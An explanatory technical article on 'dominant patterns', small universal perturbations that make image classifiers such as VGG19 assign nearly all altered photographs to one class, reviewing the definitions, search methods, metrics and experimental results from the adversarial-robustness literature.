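# Dominant patterns in deep networks: when a fixed pattern overrides the input and determines the prediction

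## What it means for a fixed pattern to override the image

A dominant pattern is a small, fixed signal that, when added to almost any image, makes a trained neural network give the same answer it gives for the signal alone. Ye, Qin and colleagues coined the term in *Dominant Patterns* (2021). Their main example is a faint, regular texture that they computed for VGG19, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. Given only the texture, VGG19 classifies it as "common iguana" with a confidence that rounds to 100%. When they added the texture to 10,000 test photographs, VGG19 classified 92.93% of them as "common iguana" too. The texture changes no colour value by more than 10 steps on a scale of 0 to 255, so people see almost no difference in the altered photographs. The network was a standard, publicly available copy of VGG19 that nobody had tampered with.

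### What the network computes

VGG19 is an image classifier, a function that takes a picture's pixel values and returns one class from a fixed list. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) describes its input as a 224 by 224 pixel colour image, or 150,528 numbers. Sixteen convolutional layers process these numbers in sequence, each sliding small filters over the previous layer's output. Three fully connected layers follow, in which every output depends on every input. The last layer produces 1,000 numbers, one per class.

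Those 1,000 raw scores are the logits, and the predicted class is the one with the highest logit. A final step, the softmax, converts logits into probabilities. Class i, with logit z_i, gets exp(z_i) divided by the sum of exp(z_j) over all classes j. The "confidence" in a prediction is the probability of the predicted class. Because of the exponential, a class whose logit is 10 higher than each of the other 999 gets a probability of about 96%. A meaningless texture can therefore be classified as an iguana with 100% confidence without closely resembling one, because the confidence reflects how far the iguana logit is above the others.

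A network's hidden features are the values that the layers before the logits compute. Many papers also use "feature" for a property of the input itself, such as how round the objects in an image are. The layers that compute the hidden features form the backbone, and the final layers turn those features into classes. In VGG19, the backbone is the 16 convolutional layers. When engineers need a classifier for a new task, they often keep a trained backbone and replace only the final layers, so a pattern that has overridden the photograph by the end of the backbone could carry over to the new classifier.

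A perturbation is a set of small changes added to an image, one for each input value. The perturbation limit is the largest change allowed to any single value. *Texture Re-scalable Universal Adversarial Perturbation* (2024) gives 10/255 as the most common limit for pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, which equals 10 on the scale from 0 to 255. When authors show these patterns in papers, they usually stretch the range from −10 to 10 over the full scale to make the texture visible, so the actual perturbation is much fainter than it looks in the picture.

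The first perturbations were each made for a single image. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) chose an image and a wrong class, then searched for the smallest perturbation that made the network return that class. They printed a set of unrelated pictures, all of which the network AlexNet classified correctly before the change and as "ostrich" after it. Each picture has its own perturbation, and a new picture needs a new search, so the result differs from the iguana case even though it looks much like it. The result also doesn't show what AlexNet would return for any of the perturbations alone.

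A universal perturbation is a single perturbation that changes the prediction for most images. Once computed, it only has to be added to each new image. *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (2021) states that universal perturbations differ technically from ordinary ones only in using one vector for all inputs, and that no natural cut-off separates universal perturbations from others.

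### Disturbing the prediction and determining it

Let f(x) be the class that the network gives to image x, and let d be a perturbation within the limit. Then f(d) is the class the network gives when the input is d alone. Comparing the conditions for four easily confused properties shows how they differ.

| Property | Condition | Where it must hold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Robustness | f(x + d) = f(x) | every image x and every d within the limit |
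| Perturbation for one image | f(x + d) ≠ f(x) | one image x and a d made for it |
| Universal perturbation | f(x + d) ≠ f(x) | one d and most images x |
| Dominant pattern | f(x + d) = f(d) | one d and nearly all images x |

A universal perturbation only has to change the network's prediction from its original class. The new class can be any other class and may still depend heavily on the photograph, so a cat may be classified as a teapot while a bus is classified as a lizard. A dominant pattern has to make the network predict the class it assigns to the pattern alone. Someone who knows that class and knows the pattern is present can therefore predict the network's answer without seeing the photograph.

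Dominance reverses the roles that the photograph and the perturbation play in robustness. When the two are added together, a robust network's prediction depends only on the photograph, but with a dominant pattern it depends only on the perturbation. Ye and colleagues call their condition "dual" to robustness only "to some extent", and the match is indeed partial, because robustness has to hold for every small perturbation, whereas dominance needs only one suitable pattern. Dominance also requires more than a lack of robustness. A single photograph with a single harmful perturbation is enough to break robustness, but a dominant pattern has to work on nearly all photographs and move them all to the same class.

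The definition in *Dominant Patterns* is stricter than anything the experiments establish, in two ways. It requires the equality to hold for all images, but the iguana texture achieves 92.93%, and that figure measures only agreement on the predicted class. The definition also requires the network's whole output vector to stay the same. Two inputs can share a top class while their other 999 logits differ, so a photograph may still affect the output even when it has no influence on the predicted class.

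### Fooling rate and dominance ratio

Each condition has its own measure. The fooling rate is the share of images whose predicted class changes when the pattern is added (f(x + d) ≠ f(x)). *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the most widely adopted measure of a universal perturbation. The rate ignores the correct label, so an image counts as fooled even if the pattern changes a wrong prediction to the right one. The dominance ratio is the share of images that, with the pattern added, receive the class the network gives to the pattern alone (f(x + d) = f(d)).

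An invented case separates the two. Take 1,000 photographs, one from each of 1,000 classes, all of which a network classifies correctly. The network classifies pattern A, on its own, as "teapot" and pattern B, on its own, as "umbrella". Adding each pattern to every photograph gives these counts:

| Outcome | Pattern A | Pattern B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Photograph keeps its class | 50 | 50 |
| Photograph moves to the pattern's own class | 930 | 11 |
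| Photograph moves to some other class | 20 | 939 |
| Fooling rate | 95% | 95% |
| Dominance ratio | 93.1% | 1.2% |

The extra image in each dominance ratio is the one real teapot or umbrella, which was in the pattern's class from the start and stays there. The patterns are equally strong by fooling rate, but pattern A determines the prediction in place of the photograph. Pattern B only changes predictions, and the 939 other photographs land in hundreds of different classes, depending on what they show.

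Real patterns differ in the same way. On VGG19, perturbations from a generator called NAG changed 83.78% of predictions, yet the most frequent class afterwards held only 1.59% of the images, according to figures that Ye and colleagues collected. Patterns computed by the same method can also differ between networks. In *FG-UAP*, Ye, Cheng and Huang (2022) computed one pattern for AlexNet and one for VGG19. Both had a fooling rate of 97.77%, but the most frequent class took 93.45% of the images on VGG19 and 35.18% on AlexNet.

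Those last figures are counted slightly differently. *FG-UAP* uses "dominance ratio" for the share of images assigned to the most frequent class, or to the few most frequent classes together, regardless of how the network classifies the pattern alone. This matches the original measure when the most frequent class is also the pattern's own class, but otherwise the two can differ widely. If 900 of 1,000 photographs became "teapot" but the network classified the pattern alone as "sponge", the most frequent class would hold 90% of the images, while the dominance ratio in the original sense could be close to zero. Ye, Cheng and Huang checked nine networks and found that the pattern's own class was the most frequent in every one, so their single-class figures are also dominance ratios in the original sense. Their totals for several classes are not comparable. On the network ResNet50, the top class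 held 51.24% of the images and the top five together held 91.64%, but only the first figure is relevant to whether a single class dominates the predictions.

Even when nobody reports the pattern's own class, the share of the most frequent class is useful because the dominance ratio can never exceed it. NAG's share of 1.59% on VGG19 therefore rules out dominance there. A high share does not prove dominance unless the most frequent class is also the pattern's own class.

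A pattern's dominance ratio also sets a lower bound on its fooling rate. If the network already puts a share b of the unaltered images in the pattern's class, every other image that ends up there must have changed class, so the fooling rate is at least the dominance ratio minus b. With 1,000 equally common classes, b is about 0.1%, so a strong dominant pattern is also a strong universal perturbation. With ten equally common classes, b is 10%, and even a pattern that sends every image to its class has a fooling rate of only 90%, because the other 10% were already there. A high fooling rate does not guarantee a high dominance ratio, as pattern B shows.

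The dominant class is the class that the network assigns to most of the images when the pattern is added, such as "common iguana" in the opening example. Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2020), in *Analysis of Dominant Classes in Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, use a looser test, under which a class is dominant if at least a third of inputs are wrongly assigned to it, so two classes can qualify at once. When an attacker chooses a class in advance and computes the pattern to produce it, the targeted success rate is the share of images that the network assigns to that class. The iguana class resulted from the search for a pattern and was not chosen in advance.

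### From dominant labels to dominant patterns

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues discovered universal perturbations and described them in *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016). With the limit at 10, they computed one perturbation for each of six networks and tested it on 50,000 photographs not used to compute it. The fooling rates ranged from 77.8% on VGG19 to 93.7% on VGG-F, a smaller network.

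Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues then drew a graph for the network GoogLeNet, with a point for every class and an arrow from one class to another whenever the predictions for most images of the first moved to the second. The graph fell into separate clusters, and within each cluster the arrows mostly pointed to a single class. They called these classes "dominant labels" and stressed that their procedure had not specified them in advance. They guessed that such labels occupy large regions in the space of possible images, but did not test this. Because the graph has several dominant labels, it shows a weaker effect than the iguana texture does. On VGG19, a perturbation made by their method sent only 15.67% of images to the most frequently predicted class.

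In *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) concluded that universal perturbations contain features of their own and that "images behave like noise to them". The usual view is the reverse, with the photograph as the signal and the perturbation as noise added to it. They based their conclusion on a comparison of the logits for the image, the perturbation and the sum of the two. If they are right, the photographs used to compute a pattern need not come from the network's training data, and they used this to make patterns from unrelated pictures.

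The dominant labels still lacked an accepted explanation. In *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation and Black-box Attack* (2021), Zhang, Benz and colleagues argued against the guess that these labels occupy large regions of the input space. Their universal perturbation for VGG16, a close relative of VGG19, caused 90.1% of images to be classified as "brain coral". Random noise that changed 42.7% of predictions sent only 0.1% to that class, which is hard to reconcile with the class filling most of the space. They proposed comparing the output for the altered photograph with the output for the perturbation alone, instead of with the output for the original. Ye and colleagues used the same comparison in the dominance condition, which is central to *Dominant Patterns* (2021) and built into its search for a pattern.

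*Dominant Patterns* also states that universal perturbations "are not dominant patterns". This is correct as a point about definitions, and NAG is a clear example, but it is too strong as a description of what searches find, because a search that aims only to disturb the network's features can still produce a dominant pattern. The method in *FG-UAP* only pushes the hidden features of the altered photograph away from those of the original, without considering the network's response to the pattern alone, yet on VGG19 it still moved 93.45% of images into the pattern's own class.

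Both views remain in use. *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2025) repeats the 2020 view that the perturbation contains dominant features that determine the prediction. *CaptionFool* (2026), a paper on image-captioning networks, defines a universal perturbation by the older condition, that it changes the prediction for most images.

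## Experiments that search for an overriding pattern

To find a dominant pattern, researchers keep a trained network's weights fixed and gradually adjust a pattern's values until adding the pattern to photographs has the effect they want. They then usually test it on photographs that weren't used in the search. The goal of the search matters because several popular goals yield patterns that fool a network on most photographs without dominating it.

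### The 2021 search, step by step

Ye and colleagues turned the dominance condition itself into the goal. Let z(x) be the list of 1,000 logits that the network computes for an input x, and let d be the pattern. If d dominates, z(d) and z(x + d) should nearly agree for every photograph x. Ye and colleagues measured the agreement by cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two lists of numbers and ignores their overall size:

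cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖a‖ is the length of a, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The cosine is 1 when a and b point in the same direction, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The search reduces the loss 1 − cos(z(d), z(x + d)), averaged over the photographs. This average reaches zero only if the logits of every altered photograph point in the same direction as the logits of the pattern alone.

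The search then runs like this:

1. Set every value of d to zero.
2. Take a batch of 32 photographs and add d to each.
3. Run the network on d alone and on the 32 sums, and compute the average loss.
4. Work out how the loss would respond to a small change in each value of d, and move each value slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.
5. Reset any value above 10 to 10 and any value below −10 to −10.
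6. Go on to the next batch, and stop after ten passes through all the photographs.

The photographs came from ImageNet, the labelled collection that VGG19's 1,000 classes come from. Ye and colleagues randomly split 50,000 of them into 40,000 for the search and 10,000 for the test. Ten passes through the 40,000 search photographs come to 12,500 updates of the pattern.

The equation for the goal in their paper mistakenly has "maximize" in front of the average loss. The loss is 1 minus the cosine similarity, so maximising it would make the two outputs less similar. Both the text and the experiments minimise it.

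The procedure needs no labels, because the loss only compares the network's outputs with each other. Both outputs in the loss depend on d, so both change at every step, and the search moves them towards each other rather than towards a fixed target. The clipping in step 5 makes success surprising, because without it the search could succeed simply by covering up the photographs.

### Why direction works better than distance

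Ye and colleagues also tried two measures of agreement other than cosine similarity on VGG19. The dominance ratio was 92.93% with cosine similarity, 30.40% with Euclidean distance, and 9.24% with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another.

The gap between direction and distance makes sense because multiplying all the logits by the same positive number can change their distance from the pattern's logits, but not their cosine similarity or the predicted class. Suppose a network with three classes gives the pattern alone the logits (10, 2, 1), one altered photograph (20, 4, 2) and another (3, 4, 1). The first photograph has the same top class as the pattern and a cosine loss of zero, but its Euclidean distance from the pattern's logits is about 10.2. The second has a different top class, but its distance is only about 7.3, so a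 search that minimises distance would count it as the better match. Such a search can also lower its loss by shrinking all the outputs, which brings them closer together without aligning their directions.

The KL result is harder to interpret. Ye and colleagues attribute the poor result to the measure's asymmetry, which they say makes it difficult to optimise. But the fraction in their printed formula is upside down, so minimising it would push the two distributions apart. This is probably another misprint. If they did run the formula as printed, though, the 9.24% is not evidence about the KL divergence.

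The comparison covers only one network, but a larger comparison by Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023), *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification*, gave a similar result. They computed universal perturbations with many losses under the same training settings. When they chose no target class in advance, a cosine loss on the logits gave the highest fooling rates overall. Their version of the loss pushes the altered photograph's logits away from the original's, and they did not report dominance. Their result therefore supports optimising direction but does not directly confirm the figures for VGG19.

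### Dominance on four networks

Ye and colleagues ran the search on four convolutional networks: VGG16, VGG19 and the much deeper ResNet152 and DenseNet121. They then repeated it with other search images. Some were everyday photographs from COCO, a collection that researchers mostly use for object detection. Others were 4,000 generated images of only four classes, made by the image generator BigGAN. The table gives the dominant class and dominance ratio in each case.

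| Network | ImageNet photographs | COCO photographs | Generated images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG16 | sock, 84.11% | church, 85.18% | brain coral, 85.78% |
| VGG19 | common iguana, 92.93% | common iguana, 87.89% | spider monkey, 55.27% |
| ResNet152 | theater curtain, 84.40% | theater curtain, 84.31% | vestment, 62.08% |
| DenseNet121 | carton, 77.51% | theater curtain, 74.30% | borzoi, 28.12% |

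With ImageNet photographs, each of the four patterns sent more than three quarters of the test images to a single class out of 1,000. The networks also classified the patterns alone with high confidence, the lowest being 93.93% for DenseNet121. Repeated runs with the same images gave the same class, but this is weaker evidence than it may seem because every run starts from the same blank pattern.

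Ye and colleagues published fooling rates for seven networks but dominance ratios for only these four, leaving out AlexNet, GoogLeNet and ResNet50. A later search found much weaker dominance on AlexNet and ResNet50.

Between about 7% and 22% of the photographs are not assigned to the pattern's class, and mostly the same photographs resist from one perturbation to the next. Zhang and colleagues computed five universal perturbations for VGG16 in separate runs and listed the photographs whose class stayed the same. Each list had between 1,282 and 1,438 of the 50,000 photographs, and any two lists had more than 1,000 in common, whereas chance would give fewer than 40. The lists also overlap between very different networks. On GoogLeNet 4,745 photographs resisted and on ResNet152 4,890 did, with 2,749 on both lists. A preliminary look suggested that the resistant photographs contain more edges,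 contrast and repeated texture than the others, and so share some of the regular texture of the patterns themselves.

### How far the pattern depends on the search images

Ye and colleagues describe the dominant pattern as a property of the network, independent of the data. The results in their table support this only in part. When COCO replaces ImageNet, the dominance ratio changes by at most about five percentage points on all four networks, and the dominant class stays the same for VGG19 ("common iguana") and ResNet152 ("theater curtain"). But the class changes from "sock" to "church" for VGG16 and from "carton" to "theater curtain" for DenseNet121. With the generated images, the dominant class differs from the ImageNet result on all four networks, and the dominance ratio falls sharply on three of them.

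Ye and colleagues blame the narrow range of the generated images. That may well be right, but the test changes several things at once. The images are synthetic, they show only four classes, and there are a tenth as many of them, so at ten passes the search makes 1,250 updates instead of 12,500. The explanation also fits VGG16 less well, because its dominance ratio is slightly higher with the generated images than with either set of photographs.

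Most of this hardly shows in the fooling rate. On VGG19, replacing ImageNet photographs with generated images lowers the fooling rate from 97.45% to 94.78%, but it lowers the dominance ratio from 92.93% to 55.27%. On DenseNet121, the generated images still give a fooling rate of 80.61%, with a dominance ratio of 28.12%. Weng and colleagues found that swapping ImageNet for COCO made little difference to fooling, but that finding does not extend to dominance.

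Zhang and colleagues ran a more pointed test in the supplement to their 2021 paper. They computed universal perturbations from photographs of one class at a time and recorded which class most test images moved to:

| Class of the search images | Dominant class |
| --- | --- |
| Carbonara | Brain coral |
| Quilt | Candle |
| Miniature pinscher | Irish wolfhound |
| Accordion | Peacock |
| Tow truck | Dome |
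| Scoreboard | Pillow |
| Sussex spaniel | Timber wolf |
| Shield | German short-haired pointer |

Each of the eight kinds of search image gave a different dominant class, and repeated runs with the same kind of image mostly gave the same class. When the perturbations were computed from quilts alone instead of all classes together, their fooling rate on test photographs fell only slightly for VGG16, from 97.4% to 91.8%. The drop was larger for ResNet152, from 90.2% to 77.6%.

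The search can also use pictures with no objects in them. Zhang and colleagues replaced the photographs with artificial "jigsaw" images made of smooth patches of varying size. The resulting perturbations fooled VGG16 on 89.48% of photographs and ResNet152 on 65.35%. Searching with random noise images gave lower rates of 72.3% and 47.2%. The search needs very few photographs if it also uses shifted, rotated and flipped copies of them. With 32 photographs, the fooling rate on VGG16 was 93.5%.

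These experiments suggest that the vulnerability is in the network, and that the images used in the search partly determine which class the pattern makes the network predict. The iguana texture is therefore better described as one of VGG19's dominant patterns than as its only one.

### Fooling without dominating

Ye and colleagues compared their pattern with four earlier kinds of universal perturbation on VGG19. GAP and NAG train a separate generator network to produce the perturbations. Zhang and colleagues designed the "2020 method" on the view that photographs act as background noise to the perturbation. The table shows the share of altered photographs that fell into the most frequent class and into the five most frequent classes.

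| Perturbation | Fooling rate | Top class | Top five classes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues | 77.80% | 15.67% | 35.01% |
| GAP | 80.10% | 8.09% | 25.99% |
| NAG | 83.78% | 1.59% | 5.85% |
| 2020 method | 94.98% | 87.30% | 88.94% |
| Dominant pattern | 97.45% | 92.93% | 95.51% |

Among the three older perturbations, the order by fooling rate is the reverse of the order by top class.

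The original search scatters photographs across classes partly because of how it builds the perturbation. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues went through the search images one at a time. Whenever the current perturbation failed to fool an image, they computed the smallest further change that would move it across the nearest boundary of its class, added that change to the perturbation and cut the result back to the size limit. They stopped once the share of fooled images was high enough. The nearest boundary can lead to a different class for every image, and no step favors sending different images to the same class. Some clustering still occurred, but it fell far short of dominance.

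With the 2020 method, by contrast, 87.30% of the photographs fall in the top class, and the next four classes together add less than two percentage points. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that this method meets some of the conditions for a dominant pattern, and they attribute this to its use of many logits instead of only the highest. Their own search gave the largest share in this comparison, but the earlier method had already produced strong concentration in one class.

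### Searches that only push features away

If a search has to ask for dominance in order to get it, then dominance could be little more than a reflection of the goal. *FG-UAP*, the 2022 method that the same group developed next, is the clearest evidence against this. Ye, Cheng and Huang took the hidden features h(x) just before the network's last layer, where the features of a well-trained network bunch together by class (an effect called neural collapse), and minimised

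cos(h(x), h(x + d))

averaged over the photographs. This goal leaves open where the altered photograph's features go. Otherwise the search is much the same, with batches of 32, clipping at 10 and no labels.

On most of the nine networks, the features ended up largely in one class, though they could have scattered in all directions. *FG-UAP* identifies the classes by their numbers in the ImageNet list, and the table gives their names.

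| Network | Most frequent class | Share of photographs | Fooling rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet | pillow | 35.18% | 97.77% |
| GoogLeNet | brain coral | 82.15% | 91.53% |
| VGG16 | brain coral | 93.32% | 98.45% |
| VGG19 | brain coral | 93.45% | 97.77% |
| ResNet50 | bubble | 51.24% | 96.23% |
| ResNet152 | theater curtain | 86.42% | 95.59% |
| DeiT-Ti | spider web | 78.10% | 92.54% |
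| DeiT-S | strainer | 63.79% | 83.47% |
| DeiT-B | umbrella | 79.32% | 85.58% |

On the three networks that appear in both papers, the share is at least as high as in the search explicitly for dominant patterns. On VGG16, it is 93.32%, compared with 84.11%. The comparison is not perfectly fair, because Ye, Cheng and Huang appear to have used the same 50,000 photographs for the search and the test. But overfitting is unlikely to explain much, because when they searched with only 1,000 photographs, one per class, the fooling rate fell by less than one percentage point on each of the six convolutional networks.

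Both searches find "theater curtain" for ResNet152, but on VGG19 "brain coral" replaces "common iguana". Brain coral is also the dominant class on VGG16 and GoogLeNet, and Zhang and colleagues found it on VGG16 with their own search. A class that recurs across separately trained networks is hard to explain by the quirks of any one of them. All of these networks learned from the same ImageNet photographs, so a cause in the training data is at least as plausible.

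AlexNet and ResNet50 are the exceptions, so pushing features away is no guarantee of a single winner.

Zhang and colleagues had compared the two goals in 2021, measuring only fooling. Pulling the altered photograph's logits towards those of the pattern gave fooling rates of 91.1% on VGG19 and 80.2% on ResNet152, while pushing them away from those of the original photograph raised the rates to 96.4% on VGG19 and 90.2% on ResNet152. Combining the goals worked less well than pushing alone. They concluded that dominance is a natural outcome of the optimisation and does not depend on the choice of loss.

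Zhang and colleagues' figure for the pulling goal on ResNet152 is well below the 94.17% that Ye and colleagues reported for essentially the same goal. Zhang and colleagues say their method takes 1,000 updates and about a minute on one graphics processor, so the shorter search is a likely reason, although nobody has tested its effect separately.

### Newer architectures

The three DeiT networks in the *FG-UAP* table are vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and use a mechanism called attention to let the features of each patch draw on those of all the others. By contrast, each convolutional filter in VGG19 covers only a small neighbourhood at a time. The transformers are harder to fool than most of the convolutional networks. But when the pattern changes DeiT-B's prediction, the new class is "umbrella" in roughly 93% of cases, compared with about 36% for "pillow" on AlexNet.

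A search on medical images gave a less clear-cut result. In *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied large vision transformers that compute features from images of tissue, and trained a simple classifier for nine tissue types on top of each. Like *FG-UAP*, their search makes the features of the altered image as dissimilar as possible to the original ones. They used 900 images, limited the pattern's size to 20, and masked random parts of the input during the search so that the pattern would work on other networks. The pattern lowered accuracy on the attacked model from 97.37% to 12.27%, while random noise of the same size had almost no effect.

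Plots of the altered features show one tight cluster instead of a separate group for each tissue type. Even so, Wang and colleagues found that the predicted probabilities were spread fairly evenly, with no consistent peak for any wrong class. They take this to mean that the pattern destroys information without favouring any class. The even spread is good evidence against the kind of dominance seen on VGG19, where the network gives its wrong answer a probability close to 1. But the same class could still lead narrowly every time, because a classifier gives similar class probabilities to images whose features are tightly clustered. The low accuracy doesn't rule this out, since a classifier that always gave the same answer would be right about 11% of the time with nine equally common classes. Counting how often each class is predicted would settle the question.

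Other recent searches also omit this count. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy, 2025) tested universal perturbations on seven networks trained without labels and one trained with them. Accuracy fell by 38% for MoCoV3, the most resistant of the seven, and by 50% for the network trained with labels. *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior* (2025) reports its results as fooling rates. Neither measure shows whether the network assigns the perturbed images to one dominant class or scatters them across hundreds.

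Searches that target a class chosen in advance do report how many images move to that class. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) made such patterns using CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and tested them on other networks that sort pictures into 100 classes. On two transformers, ViT and Swin, the patterns moved between 87.1% and 97.9% of images to the chosen class for each of five targets. On the five convolutional networks, the pattern for one of those targets, "road", moved only 14.6% to 26.5% of images. A fixed pattern can therefore override most inputs to a transformer, and how well it works for a given class depends on the architecture. Because the class was chosen beforehand, these results cannot show whether a search without a target would also have moved most images to a single class.

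The most recent example, *PrivMark* (2026), describes a way of altering pictures so that vision-language models, which answer questions about images, do not leak private information from them. The method uses a generator designed to produce a different starting perturbation for each image, but after training it produced nearly the same one every time. The average cosine similarity between two of its outputs was 0.952, and 93.6% of their total energy (the sum of their squared values) lay along one shared direction. This suggests that training in newer systems can also favor one perturbation for all images. It does not measure dominance, because the comparison did not include the model's answers to the shared pattern alone, and a later step adapted the pattern to each image.

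### What a successful search proves

A successful search proves that a dominant pattern exists, even if no one can explain why it works. Anyone with a copy of VGG19 can test the iguana texture by adding it to new photographs and counting how many the network classifies as iguanas. A failed search shows only that one method did not find a dominant pattern. Two attempts at the same goal on ResNet152 reached 80.2% and 94.17%, so the 35.18% on AlexNet may reflect the network or only the search method.

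Finding one pattern also does not show that it is the only one. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed five perturbations for GoogLeNet by shuffling the search images into different orders. All five looked alike in style, but the cosine similarity between any two was at most 0.1, so they were almost perpendicular. Ye, Cheng and Huang adapted their search to aim for particular classes on VGG16 and tried ten besides brain coral. Each of the ten patterns sent between 72.67% and 83.67% of photographs to its class, compared with 93.73% for brain coral. Patterns can thus override the network in favour of many classes, and a search with no target class finds the one it reaches most easily from its starting point with the images at hand.

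The existence of a pattern also doesn't imply that it influences the network's answers on ordinary images. The search covers combinations of pixel values that a camera is unlikely to produce, and keeps whichever has the largest effect. The iguana texture may have nothing to do with how VGG19 recognises iguanas, or with the mistakes it makes on unaltered pictures. The dominance ratio also counts only final answers, so it could be the same whether the photograph's information was lost in the early layers or remained almost to the end and was then outweighed. Distinguishing these cases requires measuring the hidden features. Ye and colleagues made some of these measurements, comparing the layers' outputs for the photograph, the pattern and the sum.

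## Measurements inside the network

Researchers study how a pattern overrides a photograph by running the network on the photograph x, the pattern d, and their sum x + d. They have compared the logits, the hidden features at successive layers, and the entropy of a layer, which is high when many of its output values are about equally large and low when a few are much larger than the rest.

### Correlation between logits

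For the comparison behind their 2020 claim that photographs act as noise, Zhang and colleagues listed the 1,000 logits that VGG19 computed for two inputs, a and b, and for their sum, c. They then measured how closely the list for the sum followed each of the other two lists, using the Pearson correlation coefficient:

r(X, Y) = cov(X, Y) / (σ_X σ_Y)

The covariance, cov(X, Y), is the average over all classes of the product of each class's difference from the average of X and its difference from the average of Y. σ_X and σ_Y are the standard deviations of the two lists. The coefficient r is 1 if the lists rise and fall together in exact proportion, 0 if they have no linear relation, and −1 if one falls in proportion as the other rises. It equals the cosine similarity of the lists after subtracting each list's average. This suits logits, because adding the same number to all 1,000 changes neither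 the probabilities nor r. The square of r is the share of the variation in one list that a straight-line fit to the other accounts for.

The method assumes that low logits carry information too. Zhang and colleagues plotted one list against the other and found that the low logits followed the same line as the high ones. If all but the top few logits were random, the points for most classes would have formed a shapeless cloud.

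They calibrated the measure on ordinary photographs. In their first example, VGG19 classified the sum of two photographs as "wood rabbit", the class of the second one. The sum's logits had a correlation of 0.88 with those of the second photograph and 0.19 with those of the first. They then repeated this with 1,000 random pairs:

| Class of the sum | Pairs | Higher correlation (average) | Lower correlation (average) |
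| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same as one of the two photographs | 445 | 0.74 | 0.27 |
| Different from both | 555 | 0.63 | 0.33 |

In the 445 pairs where the sum kept the class of one photograph, that photograph had the higher correlation 96% of the time, compared with about 50% expected from guessing. In the other 555 pairs, the sum kept neither photograph's class. The gap between the two correlations was smaller in those pairs, averaging 0.30 instead of 0.47, but it varied so much from pair to pair that it can't reliably show whether a sum kept either class.

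### Universal patterns compared with noise

Gaussian noise changed the logits little. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.1 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, or about 25 steps on the scale from 0 to 255, and the correlation between a photograph's logits before and after adding it was still 0.91. Universal patterns are limited to 10 steps, so size alone can't explain their effect.

*Supplementary Material to Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2020) gives results for one photograph on each of three networks. In each cell of the table, the first number is the correlation between the logits for the sum of the photograph and the added signal and the logits for the photograph alone. The second is the correlation between the logits for the sum and the logits for the added signal alone.

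| Added signal | VGG19, lorikeet | ResNet152, space shuttle | AlexNet, water tower |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Noise | 0.97 / 0.21 | 0.97 / 0.24 | 0.92 / 0.56 |
| Universal, targeted | 0.06 / 0.95 | −0.12 / 0.91 | 0.10 / 0.89 |
| Universal, untargeted | 0.14 / 0.84 | −0.04 / 0.76 | 0.25 / 0.62 |
| Single-image, targeted | 0.62 / 0.25 | 0.69 / 0.17 | 0.42 / 0.37 |
| Single-image, untargeted | 0.95 / −0.01 | 0.94 / −0.11 | 0.98 / 0.06 |

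The targeted universal patterns controlled almost all the logits. When VGG19 was given the sum of a lorikeet image and a pattern, the pattern's own logits accounted for about 90% of the variation in the sum's logits (a correlation of 0.95, squared), and the lorikeet image's logits accounted for less than 1%. The network classified the sum as "sea lion", the target, with confidence that rounds to 100%.

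With the untargeted patterns, the photographs' logits still had little or no correlation with the sum's, but confidence in the new classes was low: 6% for "Yorkshire terrier" on VGG19, 16% for "chow" on ResNet152 and 7% for "bib" on AlexNet. A high correlation with the pattern therefore does not guarantee the confident, uniform predictions that the iguana texture produces, because a pattern can shape most of the logits without raising any one class far above the others.

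AlexNet's result for noise points to a problem with the baseline. Zhang and colleagues assumed that unrelated inputs have nearly uncorrelated logits. But three correlations constrain one another:

r(a, b) ≥ r(a, c) r(b, c) − √[(1 − r(a, c)²)(1 − r(b, c)²)]

Correlations of 0.92 and 0.56 imply that the logits for the water tower and for the noise have a correlation of at least 0.19 with each other. One possible reason is that some classes tend to get higher logits whatever the input. The untargeted pattern's correlation of 0.62 on AlexNet is only slightly higher than the 0.56 for harmless noise. The stronger evidence for the pattern's influence is that the photograph's own correlation drops from 0.92 with noise to 0.25 with the pattern.

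Some photographs still determine the prediction even with a universal pattern added to them. VGG19 classified one photograph of a pineapple as "pineapple" with more than 99.9% confidence after Zhang and colleagues added such a pattern. The logits for the photograph alone correlated with those for the sum at 0.96 when the pattern was untargeted and 0.85 when it was targeted. The photograph also determined the prediction when they added a picture of a jeep to it. Dominance therefore depends on the photograph as well as the pattern, which fits the finding that mostly the same photographs resist each universal perturbation.

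### Perturbations made for one image

The untargeted single-image perturbations barely changed the photograph's logits but still changed the predicted class. The prediction changed to a similar class in VGG19 (from "lorikeet" to "macaw"), ResNet152 (from "space shuttle" to "airliner") and AlexNet (from "water tower" to "beacon").

The predicted class can change even when the correlation between the old and new logits is high, because the class depends only on the largest of the 1,000 logits. In a hypothetical list with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 3, the top class has a logit of 20 and another class has 8. Raising the 8 to 21 changes the prediction, but the correlation between the two lists is still about 0.99.

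These perturbations resemble noise when the network receives them alone, since their logits have almost no correlation with those of the altered photograph. Zhang and colleagues concluded that a single-image perturbation forms features only in combination with its own photograph. They also pointed out that computing the perturbation from the photograph breaks the method's assumption that the two inputs are independent. Targeted single-image perturbations fall between the extremes, and on AlexNet the correlations were nearly equal, at 0.42 and 0.37.

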